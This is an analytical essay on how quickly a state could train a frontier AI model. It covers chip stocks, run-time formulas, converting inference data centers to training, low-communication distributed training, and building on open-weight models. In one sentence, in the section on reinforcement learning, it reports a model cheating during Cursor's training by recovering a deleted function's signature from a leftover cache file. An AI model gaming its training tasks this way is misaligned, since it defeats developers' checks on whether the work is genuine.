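Most of the world's AI chips don't belong to a frontier project even in peacetime. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest American developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned the chips or rented them:

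| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, a bit under a third of the 20 million chips sold. Cloud customers, other AI companies and the technology giants' own products use much of the rest. The totals for OpenAI and SpaceXAI are more certain than those for Google and Meta, which don't reveal how they divide their chips between their AI labs and everything else. All five totals are almost a year old, and OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

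Outsiders know more about how OpenAI divides its computing than about how any other company does. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and development and serving customers in 2025, whereas research took the larger share in 2024. The 2024 research computing cost about $5 billion. About $500 million of that, or 10%, went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, basic research and generating artificial training data.

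The $500 million is the least reliable of these numbers. Epoch AI estimated it from the likely cost of the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025, a slightly different period from the spending. No equally detailed breakdown exists for 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI reported that research spending was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, which at least fits the even split, since a third of $50 billion is just under $17 billion.

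Inference may take a larger share of computing across the industry than it does at OpenAI. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, projects it at about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. This figure comes from a secondary source and deserves little weight, but a larger share than OpenAI's is plausible because most companies that buy AI chips aren't trying to build frontier models.

A developer could make its final training run several times larger by stopping its experiments, without cutting off any customers. The half of OpenAI's computing used for research came to about 870,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. But a state that needs its own experiments would need more computing than the final run uses, and if it had to repeat OpenAI's 2024 pattern, it would need ten times as much in total. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works from the leader can skip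 much of this experimentation, so the computing a state needs depends heavily on whether it already employs people who know which methods work.

### The run-time formula

The length of a training run is

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times s \times u}$$

where $C$ is the total FLOP the run needs, $N$ the number of chips, $s$ the top speed of one chip and $u$ the utilization, the fraction of that speed the run actually achieves. The largest training run for which Epoch had published an estimate as of September 2025 was that of Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 100,000 H100s, again at 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilization,

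$$T = \frac{5\times10^{26}}{10^{5}\times10^{15}\times0.4} = 1.25\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 145 days. One million would take 14.5 days.

The table repeats the calculation for some of the fleets above, and for a run ten times larger.

| Fleet | H100 equivalents | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 179 days | 4.9 years |
| A large cluster of 2024 | 100,000 | 145 days | 4.0 years |
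| OpenAI's research half, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 17 days | 166 days |
| Slightly less than Colossus 2 | 1 million | 14.5 days | 145 days |
| All of China | 3 million | 4.8 days | 48 days |
| Under half of the United States | 10 million | 1.4 days | 14.5 days |

Utilization is fairly well known. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43% for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained on up to 16,384 H100s. At 30% utilization the million-chip run would take 19 days, and at 50% it would take under 12. Training in 8-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit could in principle halve the time, because an H100 is about twice as fast at it, though developers have to keep the lower precision from degrading the model. The FLOP total is much less certain than utilization, because xAI has not published one and Epoch had to infer it.

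The formula gives only the training part of breakout time, so preparation and conversion would come on top.

### Why a run can't shrink to an afternoon

Under the formula, using ten times as many chips always cuts the training time to a tenth. At some point this stops being true, so the shortest times in the table are unrealistic.

Developers adjust a model's weights in a sequence of steps, one batch of text at a time. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps can't run at the same time. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, in batches that grew to 16 million tokens, or roughly a million steps. Even if a bigger cluster cut each step to one second, the run would take about 12 days.

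The obvious remedy is to use larger batches and fewer steps. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues worked out what this costs in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). They found that the number of steps $S$ and the number of training examples $E$ needed to reach a given performance roughly obey

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1.$$

Here $S_{\min}$ is the number of steps needed with unlimited data, and $E_{\min}$ is the number of examples needed with unlimited time. At the critical batch size, a run uses twice the minimum of both. Making the batch ten times larger than that cuts the steps from 2 to 1.1 times their minimum but raises the examples from 2 to 11 times theirs. The developer would use ten times the chips and 5.5 times the computing to save 45% of the time, and no batch size could save more than half. The critical batch size increases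 as a model gets better, so bigger runs can use more chips.

When a developer spreads a model and a batch over more chips, each chip also has less arithmetic to do before it must exchange results with the others, so it spends more time waiting. Breakdowns become more frequent too. Over 54 days, Meta's cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a million H100s would have one every three minutes, so the operator would have to keep the run going through failures instead of restarting it each time.

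*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates the communication limit for three-month training runs on hardware of that time. In its model, utilization starts to fall significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are infeasible even at low utilization. The paper adds that larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, could raise both limits.

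That result is a maximum size for a fixed time, but it can be roughly converted into what breakout time requires, the minimum time for a fixed size. Doing 10²⁸ FLOP in three months takes about 3.2 million H100s at 40% utilization, so about that many can work together efficiently on a run that large. A Grok 4-sized run is 20 times smaller and can't keep as many chips busy, because its model and batches are smaller. If the useful number of chips grows with the cube root of the run's size, the limit for Grok 4 is about 1.2 million chips and 12 days. If it grows with the square root, the limit is about 700,000 chips and 20 days. Both exponents are assumptions, and newer chips with faster links should shorten the minimum time. Still, 14.5 days on a million chips seems close to the practical minimum for a run of this size, and 1.4 days on ten million is not achievable.

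Commercial runs are a poor guide to the shortest possible training time, because developers have little reason to approach it. Heffernan cites an Epoch finding that frontier runs have been getting about 1.5 times longer each year. A company that can train for four months on a cheaper cluster will usually do so, but a state in a hurry might pay for extra chips to finish sooner, even if some of their capacity were wasted.

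### A run ten times larger

Grok 4, released in July 2025, is now a dated basis for comparison. No public estimate exists of the computing used to train the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say how long it would take to reproduce one. Heffernan, citing Epoch, reports that the training computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year over the longer term. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release, training runs would reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2026. The trend doesn't reliably predict the computing used for any one model. For example, GPT-5 used less training computing than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into post-training, and Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger runs afterward.

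A run of that size would take a million H100 equivalents 145 days instead of 14.5, and a 100,000-chip cluster would be too slow to be practical. The larger run can use more chips than the smaller one before efficiency starts to suffer. By the same rough conversion, that would happen at around 2.3 to 2.5 million chips, which would finish the run in about two months. That many chips is a tenth of the American stock and roughly three-quarters of China's.

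## How quickly could data centers that serve customers be switched to training?

The run times above apply to chips already set up for training. An operator has to convert an inference fleet first, and the time this takes depends mostly on how fast the chips can exchange data with one another.

### Hardware for training and for inference

In training, all the chips work on one set of weights and share their updates to it several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports. In inference, the operator loads a complete copy of the model onto each group of chips and sends each request to one group, so the groups have little reason to exchange data.

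Links get slower as the chips get farther apart. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, a report on training over the internet, put the speed at hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens of gigabytes between servers. Nvidia now sells racks that connect 72 chips with the faster kind of link. Each has ports for another 28.8 terabits a second to the rest of the site, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

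Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the developer shares the adjustment to each one as a 16-bit number. The usual method sends about twice the total, or 32 terabits, through each participant's connection at every training step. That takes just over a second through the ports of one such rack and 53 minutes through a 10-gigabit internet line. A site that serves customers a million tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, sends out only 32 megabits a second. Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this gap wide enough that a group of chips could serve text efficiently over a connection too slow for sharing training updates (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

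An inference site needs fast links within each group of chips, because the largest models don't fit on one chip. The links between groups can be much slower, so an operator who expects only to serve customers can save money on them. The lack of fast links between groups is the main physical obstacle to converting the site to training.

Memory is a smaller problem. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, including the running averages used to adjust the weights, whereas inference takes one or two bytes per weight plus working memory for each conversation. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 16 terabytes for training, compared with one or two for inference before counting the working memory. A hundred thousand H100s have 8,000 terabytes in total, so engineers have to spread each copy of the model over more chips but won't run out of memory.

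The site's storage would also need some work. The 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model would fill about 62 terabytes at 4 bytes each, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line could deliver in about 14 hours. The developer must also save the state of the run often enough to recover from breakdowns. An inference site has less need for this because other machines can take over when one fails.

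Epoch AI describes training's power demand as fairly predictable and that of inference and research as far more variable. That is true over hours, but training's power use can fluctuate more from second to second. Meta reported that when tens of thousands of chips paused or restarted together during Llama 3 training, the site's power use changed abruptly by tens of megawatts. A site designed to serve customers may need batteries or software to smooth these changes, and enough cooling to run every chip hard for weeks.

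The chips themselves are usually suitable. Nvidia's main data center chips and Google's TPUs do both jobs, and specialized inference chips are the exception.

### Large campuses

Companies already use the same chips for training and for serving customers. Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that a developer can use the chips that trained a frontier model to run a vast number of copies of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that the number is in the millions. Epoch AI expects a campus's power use to become less regular once the campus switches from training to inference and research.

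This evidence is mostly about switching data centers from training to serving customers, which is easier than the reverse because the training network is already in place. No company appears to have published how long it takes to return a whole campus to training, so any estimate has to be built from estimates of the individual steps.

Reassigning the chips is quick. Google's training software can drop a failed block of chips from a run and continue with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its simulations that this takes tens of seconds. A government willing to cut customers off could clear a campus within hours. If it wanted to keep serving them, the operator would need perhaps a few days to move them to other sites, and some would have to accept slower service. Copying the data and software would take about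 another day.

Testing probably takes the longest. At an inference site, a faulty cable may disable one group of chips for a while, but the same fault can stop a training run that uses every chip on the campus. Engineers therefore have to find the weak parts and tune the software at full scale.

One rough check is Colossus 1, then a cluster of 100,000 chips, which Nvidia said in October 2024 began training 19 days after its first rack arrived. The early work may have used only part of the cluster, but the engineers also had to install the machines, which a converted campus would already have. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that conversion would take one to three weeks at a campus with fast links between its racks, and less than a week at one that was training until recently.

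A campus without those links would need new switches and cables. Installing them might take two to four months if the parts were available, though this is also an assumption. The upper end is about as long as the fastest construction of an entire frontier data center.

Building a new data center can take much longer if it needs power from the grid. Epoch AI reports that US utilities take over 55 months to process requests for connections above 200 megawatts. Companies avoid some of that wait by generating their own electricity, as Musk's company did for Colossus. An existing campus already has power, so converting one saves a state at least three months in most cases, and possibly several years.

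Conversion time matters most for the shortest runs. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 14.5 days on a million H100 equivalents, so three weeks of conversion would more than double the total time. The same delay would add about 15% to a run ten times larger.

### Regional sites

Operators often spread inference over many locations, partly to be near customers and partly because power is easier to find in smaller amounts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training is usually less sensitive to delay than inference, since nobody is waiting for an answer. But distance between the sites can still slow training, because ordinary methods stop at every step until all the chips have exchanged their updates, and a signal can take 20 milliseconds or more to travel between regions.

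An operator can deal with this by paying for much faster connections. Epoch AI worked out how 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, could carry out a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's. The sites would exchange updates about every five seconds. A signal would cross the network in only 24 milliseconds, but the volume of data would require a capacity of 6 petabits a second, 30 times that of a large transatlantic cable. With that capacity, each exchange would take under a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer, even if training stopped during every exchange.

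The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Getting permits for it in many states would be harder than paying for it. Epoch doesn't say how long the network would take to build, but a year or more is a reasonable assumption for a country starting from nothing.

Some companies have already tried training across several data centers, over shorter distances or at a smaller scale. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and that in 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft is planning a network of large data centers for training across regions. A state that took over such a network would already have the links between data centers.

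### Training with fewer exchanges

The alternative to faster connections is to use them less often. Google researchers introduced a method for this in 2023 called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, $H$. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved. If $\theta$ stands for the common weights at the start of a round and $\theta_m$ for those of site $m$ at the end, the average change across $M$ sites is

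$$\Delta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta-\theta_m).$$

The developer treats $\Delta$ as a direction for improving the common model and applies it with momentum, so changes that persist over several rounds count for more. Every site starts the next round from the updated model.

Exchanging updates only once every $H$ training steps cuts the total traffic by a factor of $H$. DiLoCo trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But the sites still had to send everything at once at each exchange. A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in parts at different times while training continues, and shrinks each number to 4 bits. Together these changes reduce the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary training.

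If a model has a trillion weights and sites exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps, with each step taking three seconds, a site would need to send about 27 gigabits a second. That is too much for a household connection but modest for a large data center.

In Streaming DiLoCo, a slow or broken site can still hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, avoids this. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more influence to those that have processed more data, and brings late sites up to date when they return. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization over the same distances. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits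 a second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

Models trained with the new method performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, averaging 64.1% on a set of benchmarks against 64.4%. Douillard, Rush and colleagues got similar results with models of up to 9 billion weights, dividing the data among eight groups of chips. They also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, and found that the new method did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training. But the physical experiments used only thousands of chips, so the evidence that the method works at frontier scale is indirect.

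Epoch AI is less optimistic about quality. It estimates from earlier DiLoCo results that training at eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending that pattern to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about 6. The two findings may be compatible, since benchmark scores for small models are coarse and could miss a loss of that size. If the factor of 1.5 held for a Grok 4-sized run on a million chips at eight sites, the run would take about 22 days instead of 14.5.

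### Spare capacity and older chips

Decoupled DiLoCo is also relevant to inference fleets, because customer demand falls at certain hours. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated this day-night cycle with a 2-billion-weight model. Four groups of chips trained throughout, and extra groups joined for parts of the run that made up half of its total computing. With twelve extra groups, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the time needed without them, with no clear loss of quality, while conventional training needed 80%. With just one extra group, Decoupled DiLoCo finished 10% sooner than with none, but conventional training took 7% longer, because setting up the extra group and exchanging data with it took more time than the group saved.

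The researchers also trained one model on two generations of Google chips that ran at noticeably different speeds. It matched the quality of a version trained with the faster chips waiting for the slower ones. This method is useful for a company that has bought its chips over several years.

*Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) reported in July that Google was researching how to train AI on idle capacity across its data centers worldwide. This is still a research aim, and nothing published shows Google routinely diverting chips that serve customers to frontier training runs.

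### Runs over the public internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates large companies that train across their own clusters from volunteers who pool their machines over the internet. A breakout would look more like the large companies' training, but the volunteers publish more about their results. The FLOP column uses the approximation of 6 FLOP per weight per token.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | Reported efficiency |
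|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | No comparable figure |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of computing |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of this kind. In each round, up to 20 participants, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. The finished model scored about as well as the similarly sized Llama 2 model, which Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different data,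 so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the method lowers quality.

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards. They split the model's layers among the participants, so no participant held all the weights. Over 40 days, machines from 330 contributors joined and left hundreds of times, but the run still came close to the quality of a conventional one.

The percentages in the table measure different things. A chip can be busy 94.5% of the time while each training step improves the model less than it would in an ordinary run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that industry demonstrations rarely report the total cost of computing and communication, which would be the fairest comparison.

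Even Covenant-72B used only about a thousandth as much computing as Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks that training over the internet at frontier scale is technically feasible and that the harder problem is getting enough people to contribute chips. A government that could direct a few cloud companies would not have that problem. The small size of the volunteer runs is therefore weak evidence that a state would fail, but nobody has publicly shown these methods working at the scale a breakout would need.

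Converting regional sites with good existing connections might take two to six weeks if the operator already has tested software for distributed training, and three to nine months if it doesn't. These ranges are assumptions too, and less certain than those for a single campus because the published experiments are so much smaller.

### Chips that can only do inference

Some chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, are designed for inference. They can do much of the arithmetic that training requires, but they may lack the memory, numerical precision or software to work out how each weight should change. Engineers could write the software in perhaps three to twelve months, but the chips would probably still train slowly.

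Inference-only chips, which couldn't train models whatever their owner did, would be a stricter option. Scher and Thiergart listed them in 2024 among the technologies that would need early development. The owner of a site that held only such chips would have to replace them before training there. That might take one to four months after the new chips arrived, since the building, power and cooling could stay. If the state had to order the chips first, the wait for delivery could be longer than the installation.

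| Site | What must change | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus that was training recently | Customers moved, training software restarted | 2–7 days | Assumption |
| Campus with fast links between racks | Also data copied, full-scale tests | 1–3 weeks | Assumption, compared with Colossus 1's 19 days |
| Campus with slow links between racks | New switches and cables | 2–4 months | Assumption |
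| Regional sites, tested software | Chips reassigned, sites tested together | 2–6 weeks | Assumption |
| Regional sites, no tested software | Distributed training developed and tested | 3–9 months | Assumption |
| Inference chips that could train | Training software written | 3–12 months | Assumption |
| Chips unable to train | Chips replaced | 1–4 months after delivery | Assumption |
| New frontier data center | Everything built | About 4 months at the fastest, 12 at gigawatt scale | Epoch AI |
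| New grid connection above 200 MW | Request processed | Over 55 months | Epoch AI |

A state would presumably choose the campuses in the first two rows. A million-chip run would need only a small part of the American fleet, so slow conversions at other sites would hardly delay it. China would have to commit about a third of its stock, including some less suitable sites, and those sites could delay the run.

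### Reinforcement learning

So far, conversion has meant switching chips from inference to training. Reinforcement learning needs both, and much of the chips' time goes to inference, which produces the model's attempts.

By the approximation used earlier, inference would account for a quarter of the arithmetic (2 of the 8 FLOP per weight) if the developer trained on every attempt. But chips generate text slowly because they spend much of their time fetching data from memory. If they reach 5% of their top speed when generating (an assumption) and 40% when training, generation takes 73% of the chip time.

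Inference's share of the computing rises further when the developer discards attempts. Prime Intellect, a company that organizes training over the internet, dropped groups of attempts that contained nothing useful to learn from when it trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the weights, so inference made up four-fifths of the total.

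This kind of inference is also easy to spread across data centers. The sites can generate attempts with a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they only need to receive new weights from time to time and send back text. A trillion weights at 8 bits each would take about 13 minutes to arrive over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a project with a million H100 equivalents would need only 200,000 of them at a site able to train. The other 800,000 could stay in an inference fleet, with no new network, and could even be inference-only chips. They would serve fewer customers or none, but switching them to the project's inference work would take almost no time.

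Training a model from scratch would still require training hardware for much of the computing. Ord cites a report that Grok 4 took roughly as much computing for reinforcement learning as for the first training phase. If four-fifths of the reinforcement learning computing was inference, then inference made up about 40% of the total, and the other 60% needed training hardware. This estimate combines ratios from two developers and is only illustrative. The inference share would be higher for a state that started from a finished model and skipped the first phase.

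### Ord's two kinds of inference

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, where a company uses extra computing power to answer a user's request, from inference during training, where a developer uses the outputs to improve a model. The chips may do the same calculations in both cases, but the results go to a customer in the first and into the next round of training in the second.

Using more inference at deployment improves a model's performance without changing its weights. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times as much computing in the first training phase, although the gains often level off after a few further tenfold increases. The extra computing is needed for every task, so if each answer takes a hundred times as much, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Inference is also easy to spread over many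 sites, so Ord expects governments to learn less about frontier models by watching the largest data centers.

Inference during training can produce a lasting gain. A developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new version to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeats this with the better model. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Each version searched through possible moves to find better ones than it would have chosen without searching, and the next version learned to choose those moves directly. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and it continued to improve for 40 days.

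Ord doubts that this will transfer easily to language models. Progress might stall after a few rounds, and when he wrote in October 2025, no company had visibly repeated AlphaGo Zero's success with a language model. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, while mathematics and programming have only partial equivalents and most other work has none. But reports that OpenAI used many runs of its o1 model to produce training data for o3 suggest that developers already use a simpler version of the idea.

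A limit that permits inference and forbids training would therefore have to specify what companies may do with a model's outputs. Otherwise a state could use much of its fleet to help develop a stronger model without converting those data centers to training. Such a rule would be difficult to check with present tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that many monitoring technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and existing prototypes have not been shown to rule out training of this kind.

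## How much time does starting from an existing commercial model save?

The run times calculated so far are for training a model from scratch, but almost any state would have a finished model to start from. Its own companies may sell one, and if they don't, it can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. The time this saves depends on what the state wants to add and how much of the necessary computation the original developer has already done.

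### Four ways to improve a finished model

Continued pretraining resumes the first phase of training, usually on a kind of text the developer wants the model to know better, and mainly adds knowledge. In 2026 the American company Cursor, which sells a programming tool, did this with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the training text was mostly code and that the prediction error fell roughly with the logarithm of the computing used, so each further improvement of the same size took several times more computing than the last. Continued pretraining also does not enlarge the network, and training only on new material can damage the model's older skills.

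Reinforcement learning adds skill at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming. It stops helping when the model solves nearly every task or none of them, because the attempts are then too similar in quality for the developer to reinforce the better ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model began to solve most of its training tasks, so Cursor had to keep selecting and creating harder ones. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version. Engineers also had to watch for cheating, as when the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

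In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on answers from a stronger one (the teacher). This takes very little computing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a set of about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, which the company used to train the final version of its reasoning model, R1, and several smaller models. An earlier version of R1 produced most of the examples, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. The set totals 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text used to pretrain V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Because distillation needs only the teacher's answers, a state could also use a rival's commercial service as the teacher. But the teacher's ability roughly limits the student's, so distillation is better for catching up than for pulling ahead.

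A developer can also enlarge the network, for example by duplicating layers, or by copying one block into several "experts" and using only a few of them for each token. The larger model starts out performing about as well as the old one and has more capacity to learn. But the copies are nearly identical at first and need a lot of training before they do different things. The more training the developer plans, the smaller the advantage over starting from scratch. When Cursor wanted a much larger model after Composer 2.5, it chose to train one from scratch, together with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total computing.

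### How much developers have saved

According to the software developer Simon Willison, DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. It used Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI reports that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 55 days.

Turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, 5% of V3's total. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips for 198 hours to make R1-Zero, an experimental version, and for about 80 hours more to make R1. Producing data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The two runs together took less than 12 days on a quarter of the chips used for V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the cost as $294,000. A state that already had V3 would have done about 95% of the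 computation for R1. That is between the shares of enrichment work already done for uranium at 20% and at 60% enrichment. These figures leave out failed experiments, which a newcomer might have to repeat.

The saving was so large because DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. This took more than ten times as much computing as the company had used before, and Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* also reports a tenfold increase over Grok 3. If pretraining and reinforcement learning took equal amounts of computation, as in the report Ord cites, a state that began with the pretrained model would have half the computation left to do.

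Cursor's Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2, may owe even less of its training compute to the open model. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Cursor's own training took 85% of the computing budget. If that budget includes Moonshot's original training, the open model supplied only 15% of the total. The figure is secondhand, and three companies are too few to establish a trend. Still, the fall in the starting model's share from 95% to 50% to 15% is what one would expect if developers were rapidly expanding post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) quotes an estimate that they could scale it up tenfold every four months, a pace Epoch expected to last little more than a year.

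Building on Kimi brought Cursor close to the frontier in programming. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The benchmark favors Cursor, which built it from its own engineers' work and trained the model inside its own software. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, also public, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7, but Moonshot reports 73.0 for the unmodified Kimi, so most of that gain may come from how Cursor ran the test. An independent index of coding agents later ranked Composer 2.5 third, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. These results cover only programming, the one field in which Cursor specialized the model.

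Post-training can also replace some of the pretraining a state would otherwise need to do. Epoch AI estimates that before September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches an older model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. If it is accurate, a state could start from a much smaller model than its target's FLOP count suggests.

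### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how scores rise with reinforcement learning. For a fixed model and set of tasks, the results followed an S-curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the share of test problems solved after $C$ units of computing, $R_0$ is the starting share and $A$ the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing that brings half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. To get a fraction $f$ of the possible gain, the developer needs

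$$C=C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/B}.$$

If $B$ is 1 (assumed for easy arithmetic), reaching 80% of the gain takes four times as much computing as reaching 50%, reaching 90% takes nine times as much, and reaching 95% takes nineteen times as much.

The ceiling depends on the method and the model. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Many other popular adjustments got the model to the ceiling sooner without raising it much. The team also fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly forecast the next 50,000, though this was for a small model solving math problems.

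The more recent *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that most developers don't reach the ceiling, because the curve usually flattens only beyond the computing available for their runs. Until then, each doubling of computing adds about the same amount to the score. In mathematics, forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the computing already used, but they were less reliable for coding and planning. A state could therefore predict fairly well what one more doubling would bring, but it would know much less about the effect of a tenfold increase, which is closer to what a breakout might involve.

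Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that it mainly selects among things the model can already do. One way to test this is to give the model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. If training only made good answers more frequent, the average score would rise but this count would not. Cursor reports that both rose steadily while it trained Composer 2, which is evidence that training does more than make good answers more frequent, at least for programming.

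The starting model matters on either view. Cursor took a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, gave it three different amounts of continued pretraining, and then applied identical reinforcement learning to each version. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also scored higher after reinforcement learning. So a state can't count on reinforcement learning alone to make up for a weak starting model.

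### Run times with half or three-quarters of the work done

If a fraction $f$ of the computation is already complete, the remaining run takes

$$T=\frac{(1-f)\,C}{N\times s\times u}.$$

Halving the work would usually cut the time by less than half, because utilization $u$ would fall. Pretraining comes first, so the remaining work is mostly reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, so the midpoint for reinforcement learning is half that for pretraining.

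The table applies this to a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on a million H100 equivalents, divided equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Utilization is 40% for pretraining, as before, and an assumed 20% for reinforcement learning. The last column adds an assumed six weeks for preparation, conversion and testing that the state can't do during the run.

| Computation already done | Run time at 40% throughout | Run time with slower reinforcement learning | With six weeks of other work |
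|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 217 days | 259 days |
| Half | 72 days | 145 days | 187 days |
| Three-quarters | 36 days | 72 days | 114 days |

If half the computation is already done, the state saves only a third of the run time and a little over a quarter of the total time. With three-quarters done, it saves two-thirds of the run time and 56% of the total. The saving is smaller for a run the size of Grok 4's, because the six weeks of other work takes just as long. With three-quarters of that run done, the total falls from 64 days to 49.

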